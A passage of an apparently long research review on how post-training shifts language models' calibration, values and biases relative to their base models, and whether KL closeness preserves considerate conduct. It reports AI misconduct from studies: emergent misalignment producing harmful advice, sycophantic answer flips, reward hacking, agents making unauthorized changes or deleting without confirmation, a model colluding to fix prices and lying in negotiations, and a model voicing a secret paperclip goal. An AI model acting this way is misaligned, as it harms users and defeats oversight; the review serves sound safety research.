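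Xie, Liu and Yao found less damage to the ranking. They further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on seven tasks. GRPO left the average AUROC almost unchanged (0.806 before and 0.809 after) and lowered the ECE from 0.163 to 0.135. DPO lowered the AUROC to 0.785 and the ECE to 0.117. RLVR therefore doesn't always raise the total calibration error, because accuracy can catch up with confidence.

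Even before this extra training, the model's confidence was nearly all or nothing. Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that looked up background text whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25.0% to only 30.6%, so fewer than 6% of answers had a confidence between those values. Confidence scores like these can't be used to tell a fairly safe guess from a doubtful one.

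Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward includes it. The reward can, for example, penalize the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.25 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.21 at 0.7, which is the minimum. An earlier method, RLCR, adds this penalty to the reward for the whole response. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

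| Qwen3-8B on five mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

### Ways to restore calibration

The simplest way to restore calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A value above 1 flattens the distribution without changing the order of the answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration on several tasks, but warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature can't repair. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF doesn't shift calibration uniformly. This method improved calibration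 by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

Choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, instead chose the temperature that brought a tuned model's probabilities closest to its base model's. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced the ECE on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 they got when they used known answers to choose the temperature.

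The method works only if researchers leave out questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose the base model gives the tuned model's choice among four options a probability of 0.2, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The temperature that comes closest to matching this probability is infinite, which makes all four options equally likely. Post-training usually makes answers more accurate, so including such questions would leave the tuned model underconfident.

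Tan and colleagues used the base model more directly, by having it score the tuned model's answers. They also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to an estimate of the base model's state. The base model's output layer then computes the probabilities from that estimate. The table gives the ECE for the final Olmo 2 7B model.

| Dataset | Tuned model's own probabilities | Linear map | Base model's scores |
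|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| MMLU | 0.247 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.271 | 0.230 |
| SQuAD | 0.446 | 0.239 | 0.213 |

The linear map restored calibration almost completely on the first two datasets and about halfway on the other two. Temperature scaling with known answers did much better on the other two, with errors of 0.074 and 0.059. But in tests with Llama 3.1 8B, using a temperature fitted on one dataset for another raised the error by an average of 0.09, while the linear map did about as well on new datasets as on familiar ones.

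A later round of SFT can also improve calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao reduced Qwen3-4B's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 this way, partly by training it on its own correct solutions. Afterward, the share of trivia questions with a lookup rose from 1.6% to 83.5% as the threshold increased from 0.1 to 0.9. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included examples of judging answers, so the model may have learned to be calibrated on those tasks rather than recovered its base model's calibration.

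### Hidden or erased

A repair can succeed even if the tuned model has lost its base model's knowledge of which answers were doubtful. Luo and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070 by matching its confidence to that of Gemma-3-12B, a base model from a different company. This can work if roughly the same questions are hard for both models, regardless of what GPT-4o retains from its own base model. Having the base model score the answers also uses information stored in the base model.

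The linear map is better evidence that the knowledge was hidden, because its only input about a given answer is the tuned model's internal state. Tan and colleagues trained it without using labels for which answers were correct. If post-training had erased the difference between doubtful and reliable answers, the map could not have recovered it. Olmo 2's last stage was RLVR, so for short trivia answers this information can survive all the usual post-training stages.

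Ma and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from their mathematics experiments, that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations. They trained a small network to predict whether the GRPO-trained model's answers were right, but on the 2024 AIME its AUROC was only 0.642, compared with 0.736 for the model's own token probabilities. However, their network received only the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, so it couldn't have detected information about correctness that remained inside the model but no longer affected its output. Tan and colleagues didn't test long reasoning, so it is still unknown whether models keep this information on the tasks where RLVR changes them most.

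Recovering calibration also does not necessarily recover the base model's predictions of human text. In the three-token example, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the tuned model's probability for "yes" from 0.9 to 0.61, much closer to the base model's 0.5. But no temperature can restore the base model's 3-to-2 ratio between "no" and "maybe", because the tuned model gives them equal probabilities.

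## Direct comparisons of values and biases before and after post-training

KL divergence, base rank and entropy describe how a model's probabilities changed, whatever the text is about. To find out whether a particular value or bias survived post-training, researchers must test both the base model and the tuned one for it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this for moral distinctions, cognitive biases, suggestibility and the prediction of human choices. Few also measured how far the models had moved, so there is little evidence on whether models that move further change their values more.

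### Questioning a base model

A base model doesn't answer questions as one consistent character. Asked "Would you return a lost wallet?", a chat model answers as the Assistant, but a base model may continue with another survey question, an essay on honesty or a thief's confession, depending on the surrounding text. So if post-training raises the probability of "yes", the model may have become more likely to answer as the Assistant without becoming more honest.

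Researchers can give the model a character in the prompt, but the result then depends partly on the character they chose. A base model continuing a nurse's diary will probably show more concern for others than one continuing a swindler's letters.

The layout of the prompt can matter just as much. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished data field labelled "decision" and measured the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject". With this ending, base models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers. With looser endings, the share fell below 10%, so rescaling those probabilities would have described only a small part of the model's predictions. They therefore dropped any pair in which either model's average share was below 80%.

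Other researchers avoid questioning the base model. Some examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text, but these show what the model can distinguish rather than what it would do. Others fine-tune several base models in the same way and compare the results. This can show that the choice of base model matters, but not how the base model itself would have behaved.

### Predicting people's choices

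Base models are better suited to questions about what people do, as Shapira and colleagues' comparison of 120 pairs showed for repeated games. They correlated each model's probabilities with 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base models' advantage depended strongly on the setting:

| Setting | Base model predicts better | Tuned model predicts better |
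|---|---|---|
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. In the one-off games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with this solution, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions. Over repeated rounds, people retaliate, return favours and bluff. Raters may not approve of such conduct, so preference tuning could make a model predict it less often.

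Base models might also be better at picking up patterns from a long record of earlier rounds. Shapira and colleagues don't establish which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain it, since the base model still won at least 94% of comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt told the models to act as a selfish, fair-minded or emotional player.

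Post-training made the same kinds of models better at predicting people's first moves and worse at predicting later ones, so no single figure for distance could show both changes. The result also concerns what models know about people more than how the models themselves act, since a model can predict retaliation accurately without ever retaliating.

### Leanings inherited from the base

The clearest evidence of inherited values comes from reward models, which developers usually build by further training a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists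 associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Both families included more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers, with averages of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

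Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, so it must have existed before post-training. They trained new reward models from the two instruction-tuned models, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. In other runs, closing the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A version based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

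Two reward models by other developers still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserved the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. If so, this would support the idea that staying near the starting model protects its values, but no run varied this term alone. Christian and colleagues tracked the gap between the two families, which doesn't show how far either had moved from its own base.

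They did, however, devise a measure that connects values with distance. If two models give a word the probabilities p and q, its score is

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The scores of all the tokens add up to half the difference between the two directions of KL. This total can be zero for two very different models, and it can also mix differences in values with differences in formatting, so the useful information is in the individual scores. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned, "Freedom" scored highest at 0.50, "Love" scored second lowest at −0.39, and the marks for bold text scored lowest at −0.51.

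Christian and colleagues checked the measure by fine-tuning a Gemma model to favour ten words connected with authority. Their score identified those words better than the alternatives they tried. Breaking a distance down by word can therefore reveal a change in values, at least in one-word answers to a question chosen to elicit it.

#### Moral distinctions inside the network

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for values in the activations of seven base models and their tuned versions. They used a theory from psychology that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they used about 200 short scenarios to find the direction in which the model's activations on those scenarios differed from its activations on other scenarios. They then measured how well this direction separated Reddit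 posts that people had labelled with the concern from other posts.

Their measure was a standardized Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how many standard deviations the scores of one group of posts would have to shift to match the other's. It was between 0.16 and 0.71 for all 35 combinations of base model and concern, so the base models could already distinguish the five concerns, though some separations were weak.

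Post-training altered these distinctions differently in each family. The separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the separation for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. All five separations shrank in Qwen2.5 7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B changed by at most 0.14 on any concern. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral distinctions learned in pretraining.

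The Wasserstein distances compare groups of posts within one model, so they don't measure the distance between a base model and its tuned version. They also don't measure how strongly a model holds any value, because a model could distinguish cruelty from kindness without favoring either. Yu and colleagues partly address this by pushing activations along each direction, which shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as expected. This shows that the distinctions affect the models' stated judgements, but not whether they affect an agent's actions, such as what it does with someone's files.

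#### Cognitive biases after swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, come closer to separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave twelve models. They tested each one for 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers with and without a misleading element. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much to allocate, and in one version they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

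Itzhak and colleagues found that models' biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. By their measure, the bias profiles of two models with the same base were about 11% closer on average than those of models with different bases. Models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than models with different data. Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had released showed the same pattern.

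So the effect is real but modest, and pretraining text may not be its only source, since T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture. The bias profiles were also not very stable. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the original tuning with a method that needs less compute and averaged the bias scores over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

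Results for three biases also measured in the base models complicate the idea that biases originate in pretraining. Bias scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the reverse of the usual human bias.

| Bias | OLMo base → tuned | T5 base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect (overvaluing sure outcomes) | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
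| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

The base models showed almost no bias, while the tuned models mostly showed a lot. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. But base models may also score near zero because they answer such questions too inconsistently for a bias to show. Either way, a tendency can depend on the base model without showing in that model's answers.

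*Value Drifts (2025)* tracked models' stances through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning brought them into line with its training data, while preference tuning on widely used datasets then changed them very little. Preference tuning could override the earlier stances when the researchers widened the gap in values between the preferred and rejected answers. How much a training stage changes a model's values therefore depends heavily on whether its data consistently favors particular values.

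### Leanings that appear or reverse

Suggestibility seems to come mostly from post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their tuned versions multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a remark such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", a wrongly answered example or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. They counted a flip whenever a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's wrong answer with it.

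| Model family | Flips by the base model | Flips by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, so a base model that answers fewer of the plain questions correctly has fewer chances to flip, but this can't explain most of the gap. Even if the Llama base model answered only a third as many correctly as its tuned version, it would still flip about 2,000 times if it were equally susceptible. A more serious possibility is that some base models barely respond to the prompt. A model that answered "A" every time would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never flip.

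Gupta and colleagues therefore also looked at the activations. They sorted the prompts by whether the tuned model had flipped its answer, then tested whether the base model's activations could separate the two groups. As a control, they repeated the test without the cue, since the flipped questions might simply be harder. In the base models of the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the tuned models, the corresponding signal was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. For explicit suggestions, however, the average improvement in the base models was 0.17. Those models' activations evidently carried information about what the user believed, even though the models rarely followed it.

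The suggestibility of Qwen's base model may come from its pretraining data, which its developers filtered and partly wrote using earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause that their comparison can't test. Qwen also provides the study's only hint that an internal distance tracks behaviour. The bias directions in its base and tuned models had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.04 to 0.10 in the other families. This is very weak evidence because it comes from one outlier among only five families.

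Post-training can also shift the same value in opposite directions in different models. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models social situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's preference. A guest might be expected to take off their shoes at a host's home but feel uncomfortable doing so. The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely. It made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the custom, with a larger shift in Mistral.

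KL divergence alone wouldn't show which way a model family had moved, and it isn't obvious which family became more human-like. Borah and colleagues also surveyed people in five countries and found that they agreed least when judging situations from their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice, but their response distributions and uncertainty never correlated with people's above 0.24. This fits the loss of variety on contested questions that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3.

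### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in response to a question about everyday life. This broad change in behavior after training on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. The chat models had already been post-trained, so the relevant distance is from those models, not from their base models.

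In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether limiting that distance prevents the broader change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful examples from one of four fields. In some runs they penalized the KL divergence from the starting model, and in others the distance between the two models' activations. Each cell below gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions from the training field.

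| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| Activation penalty | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed about 90% of the broad misalignment. This is the best evidence in these studies that keeping a model close to its starting point can preserve its behavior. The activation penalty did almost nothing at the strength tested, so the choice of distance measure matters. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all four fields.

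The last row shows that a model can learn the harmful task fully and still behave well elsewhere. For those runs, Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary questions and answers to the training data, choosing answers to which earlier misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This worked about as well as restraining the model everywhere, and the model still learned the narrow task.

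The KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning, because it discourages any large change in the model's predictions, good or bad. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the swapped problems, but the model trained with the penalty stayed at 0–1%. On questions about Faroese texts, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%).

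A smaller change to a model's weights may even do more damage to its behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues in which becoming broadly misaligned took a smaller change to the weights than learning only the narrow harmful behaviour.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit? (2026)* measured how far fine-tuning shifted three models toward particular misaligned responses. The models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively, gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. On ten fixed, held-out pairs of responses, fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned response relative to the aligned one by an average of 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. These shifts were nearly equal even though the financial model gave misaligned answers noticeably more often. The misaligned responses in the pairs all came from the medical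 model, which may have hidden some of the difference.

#### A return to the base model?

One explanation is that narrow fine-tuning undoes the safety training and brings back the base model's behavior, as Padmanabhan and colleagues found with skills. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by comparing misaligned Qwen models with the pretrained model question by question. On their two larger question sets, the correlation between the models' harmlessness scores averaged 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores. The misaligned models' average scores also usually differed from the pretrained model's. Misaligned models therefore don't simply revert to their base, though some of its tendencies may resurface.

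Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted the narrow training data more closely. How much a model has learned from bad examples therefore helps predict how it will behave outside that data.

The spread of misalignment depends on how close a question is to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the starting model's activations on 822 questions and on the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was to the centre of that data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question would probably be less accurate. The method measures the distance between texts as the starting model represents them, not the distance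 between two models.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the view, which Marks and colleagues share, that the fine-tuned model has adopted a different persona. When they used a prompt instead of training to make a model behave badly, harmfulness showed no such relation to distance. This shows that the two methods work differently, but it doesn't rule out every version of the persona view, because a persona learned in training might also appear more readily in familiar situations.

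A disposition learned in pretraining can persist through ordinary post-training but be lost quickly under narrow fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* compared four models that differed in their pretraining data. Some behaved much better than others after ordinary post-training, but all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and no pretraining method was consistently more resistant.

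The effect may be less stable than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* found that a difference in response length between the datasets explained much of why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. With the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Unmentioned side effects

Researchers have done much less work on concern for consequences that nobody mentioned, which is the disposition in the disk-space example. A search found no studies that test for it in matched base and tuned models. The closest studies start from models that are already post-trained.

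*Task Success Is Not Enough (2026)* tested 11 tuned models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked every change an agent made against the changes the user had authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, so also commenting on the linked internal ticket counts as an unauthorized change. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

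Most of the problems came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two messages fit the description. Agents had instructions to ask in these cases, but acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs. This part of the test therefore measures obedience as well as concern. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

Models with similar success rates could differ widely in how often they made unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 achieved it in 87.6% and made unauthorized changes in 23.9%. The test can't measure how much of that gap comes from post-training.

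Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested models before and after further training, but their "base model" is the model before their own fine-tuning. Their prompts also stated the rules, including one to confirm before any irreversible action. On one test set, the starting model still deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times. Fine-tuning taught models to confirm first when using familiar tools, but they did so much less often with tools they hadn't seen in training. The study found that the models had learned to link confirmation to particular tool names. An agent trained this way might ask before deleting a calendar event but cancel a customer's order without asking.

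## Whether a small distance shows that human dispositions were kept

People who expect a tuned model to keep ordinary human dispositions because it stays close to its base model are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The base model's distribution carries human dispositions, such as concern for consequences that nobody mentioned.
2. The tuned model is close to the base model.
3. Two models that are close on the text researchers measured will behave alike in the situations that matter.

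If these claims are all true, the tuned model has kept the human dispositions. The hardest claim to defend is that a small measured distance means similar behavior, because a few nats of KL divergence can make a very rare act common. The claims about the base model and about the tuned model's closeness to it also have problems.

### Careless and cruel writers

A base model can continue text written by swindlers, bullies and people who delete files without checking them, so a tuned model that matched its base perfectly would sometimes be careless.

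On the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, the careless characters needn't matter if post-training selects a considerate one. They treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Insecure code that nobody asked for is evidence of a malicious or careless author, which is how they explain emergent misalignment. If the prompt requests insecure code, the same code is evidence only that the Assistant does as it is told, and training on it no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

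They also describe evidence that the character existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Suppose the base model portrays some kind of character in a share s of its responses. A tuned model that always portrays that character, and otherwise writes as the base would, has a KL(tuned ‖ base) of −ln s, however long the responses are. That is 0.5 nats for a character with a 60% share and 4.6 nats for one with a 1% share. A small KL therefore favours common characters only weakly. The character the model portrays depends mostly on what the training examples reward, and the KL doesn't identify it.

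The selected character also does not have to be a considerate person. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The Assistant can also resemble machines from fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover.

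Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human examples, as it has in chess programs, and they expect larger-scale post-training to give it more opportunity to do so. They discuss the possibility of a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try different characters until one worked, even if none of the characters had that goal. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they hadn't measured this.

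The base model also differs from the people it imitates. Pretraining reduces KL(people ‖ base), which heavily penalizes a model for missing things that people write but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to things nobody would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tuned model can therefore be close to its base and infinitely far from people. Suppose careful people never delete the backups, while the base and tuned models both delete them 1% of the time. Then KL(people ‖ base) is 0.01 nats and KL(tuned ‖ base) is zero, but KL(tuned ‖ people) is infinite.

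### Close to which model

Most published KL values don't show that a finished assistant is close to its base. The reference model is usually already instruction-tuned, as Lambert notes, and many newer recipes have no KL penalty. Developers can also run several rounds of training and measure KL in each round from the previous round's model.

The distance can grow quickly over those rounds. In analyzing repeated RLHF, Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of the KL adds across rounds, based on how the KL grew in their own runs. Ten rounds of 1 nat each would then put the final model 100 nats from where it started, even though no single round looked large. This is a simplifying assumption, and a later round could also move the model back toward its starting point.

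The work on RL's Razor suggests that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty. That doesn't cover SFT on text by other models, which caused most of the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think. But anyone with access to both the base and the finished model can measure the whole distance directly. Researchers could therefore supply the missing figures, and for some models the distance may turn out to be small.

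### How much a few nats can change

Even a correct, small KL from the true base leaves a lot of room for changes in conduct. Let p be the base model's probability of some behaviour and q the tuned model's. The chain rule splits KL(tuned ‖ base) into two parts: the KL for whether the behaviour occurs, and the average KL between the two models' responses once that is settled. The second part can't be negative, so

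KL(tuned ‖ base) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The two sides are equal if training changes only how often the behaviour occurs and leaves everything else in proportion, so a perfectly targeted change moves the model exactly this far.

Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a thousand to one in two requires a distance of 2.8 nats from the base model, and raising it from one in a million to certainty requires 13.8 nats. Only the two probabilities enter the formula, so the distance is the same whether the behaviour is using a stock opening phrase or deleting somebody's photographs. The table gives the highest probability a tuned model could reach at different distances from its base.

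| KL(tuned ‖ base), whole response | Behaviour at one in a thousand in the base | Behaviour at one in a million in the base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% |

A firmer disposition against a harmful act in the base model helps surprisingly little. If the base model is ten times less likely to commit the act, the distance required to make the act certain grows by only 2.3 nats.

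These are upper limits, and in most training the KL comes from changes to wording, layout and other harmless things. The limits matter because a KL figure doesn't show which changes produced it, as Gao and colleagues' warning about small, well-aimed changes implies.

Averaging over ordinary prompts makes the problem worse. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a request for an agent to clear disk space. On that prompt, the tuned model always deletes the photographs, while the base model would do so one time in a million. The two models are identical on the other 999 prompts. The KL is 13.8 nats on the disk-space prompt but averages 0.014 nats over the whole set, so a researcher who saw only the average would reasonably conclude that almost nothing had changed.

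Long tasks cause a similar problem. If an agent may differ from its base model by 0.1 nats at each step, an act that the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of taking at each step can rise to a 1.2% chance. Over 100 steps, the agent could then carry out the act at least once in about 70% of tasks, while the base model would do so in about one task in 10,000.

The bound is reassuring only when the KL is very small in the situation that matters. At 0.001 nats, an act with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model could still rise to about one in 4,400, but no higher. Using the bound this way requires measuring the KL on prompts like the disk-space request and knowing how often the base model would do harm there, which is hard to estimate for rare acts.

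### Why training might keep considerate conduct anyway

The bound covers the worst case for a given KL, which ordinary training doesn't search for. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own responses, so training can reinforce an act only after the model has produced it. If the base model would do something once in a million responses, a run that samples 100,000 responses has less than a 10% chance of including it, unless the act becomes more likely during training.

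The forum post about the burning building relies on this idea. A model that has learned to carry someone's mother out through the front door shouldn't blow up the building, however high the expected reward, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. This is a good reason to expect fewer bizarre solutions, but it is less reassuring about ordinary carelessness. The chance that a base model deletes a large folder without asking is probably higher than one in a million, so the model would soon try it during training, and training would reinforce it if the reward counted only the space freed.

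The sceptical reply to that post warns of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developers intended. It describes a model reasoning in long, well-written paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that it should cheat. For example, an agent might write that the backup folder is the largest, that nobody has opened it since March and that the user needs the space urgently. Even the base model might then expect the agent to delete the folder.

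The reply is an intuition rather than an experimental result, and it slightly understates what the penalty covers, because a KL over the whole response includes the choice of plan as well as the choice of words. But a change of plan can add little to the KL. If the tuned model always takes an option that the base takes half the time, at each of ten points in its reasoning, the total is 6.9 nats. The base would follow the same path only about once in 1,000 attempts, even though each step is one it often takes.

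#### The base model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) makes the hopeful view more precise. It shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If two plans free the same amount of space, and so earn the same reward, and the original model prefers the considerate one by 99 to 1, the ideal trained model will prefer it by the same ratio.

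Often, however, the careless plan will get a higher reward. Suppose the considerate plan gets 0.8 because it leaves some large folders alone, while the careless one gets 1.0. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 raises the probability of the careless plan from 1% to 7%. At 0.05 the probability reaches 36%, and at 0.01 the model chooses the careless plan almost every time. Concern for unmentioned consequences usually takes more time or gives worse results, so a reward for results would discourage it.

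#### Quantilization

A KL penalty also resembles the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from, for example, the top 10%. A quantilizer told to reduce cancer rates would be unlikely to do so by making people die of something else, because people rarely take such actions.

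Taylor proved that a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction f causes at most 1/f times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, because it never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/f. If the base model would delete the photographs one time in a million, an agent picking from the top 10% does so at most one time in 100,000. Best-of-ten sampling has the same limit, since it also multiplies a response's probability by at most ten.

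A KL penalty doesn't provide this protection. The quantilizer in the example has a KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the trusted distribution. Another model with the same KL could delete the photographs 20% of the time, which is about 20,000 times as often as the quantilizer could. Quantilization limits how much any single action's probability can grow, while a KL penalty limits only the average log-ratio, so a model can make one action far more likely if it changes the probabilities of the others only a little.

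MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution and do badly in repeated games. For example, suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, each of which the base would choose 10% of the time. The base would complete the plan one time in a million, but an agent that picks from the top 10% separately at each step could complete it every time. An agent that runs hundreds of commands faces a similar risk.

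### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from mistakes in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when it can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa et al. treat the reward for a response as its true quality plus an error, and ask how rare very large errors are.

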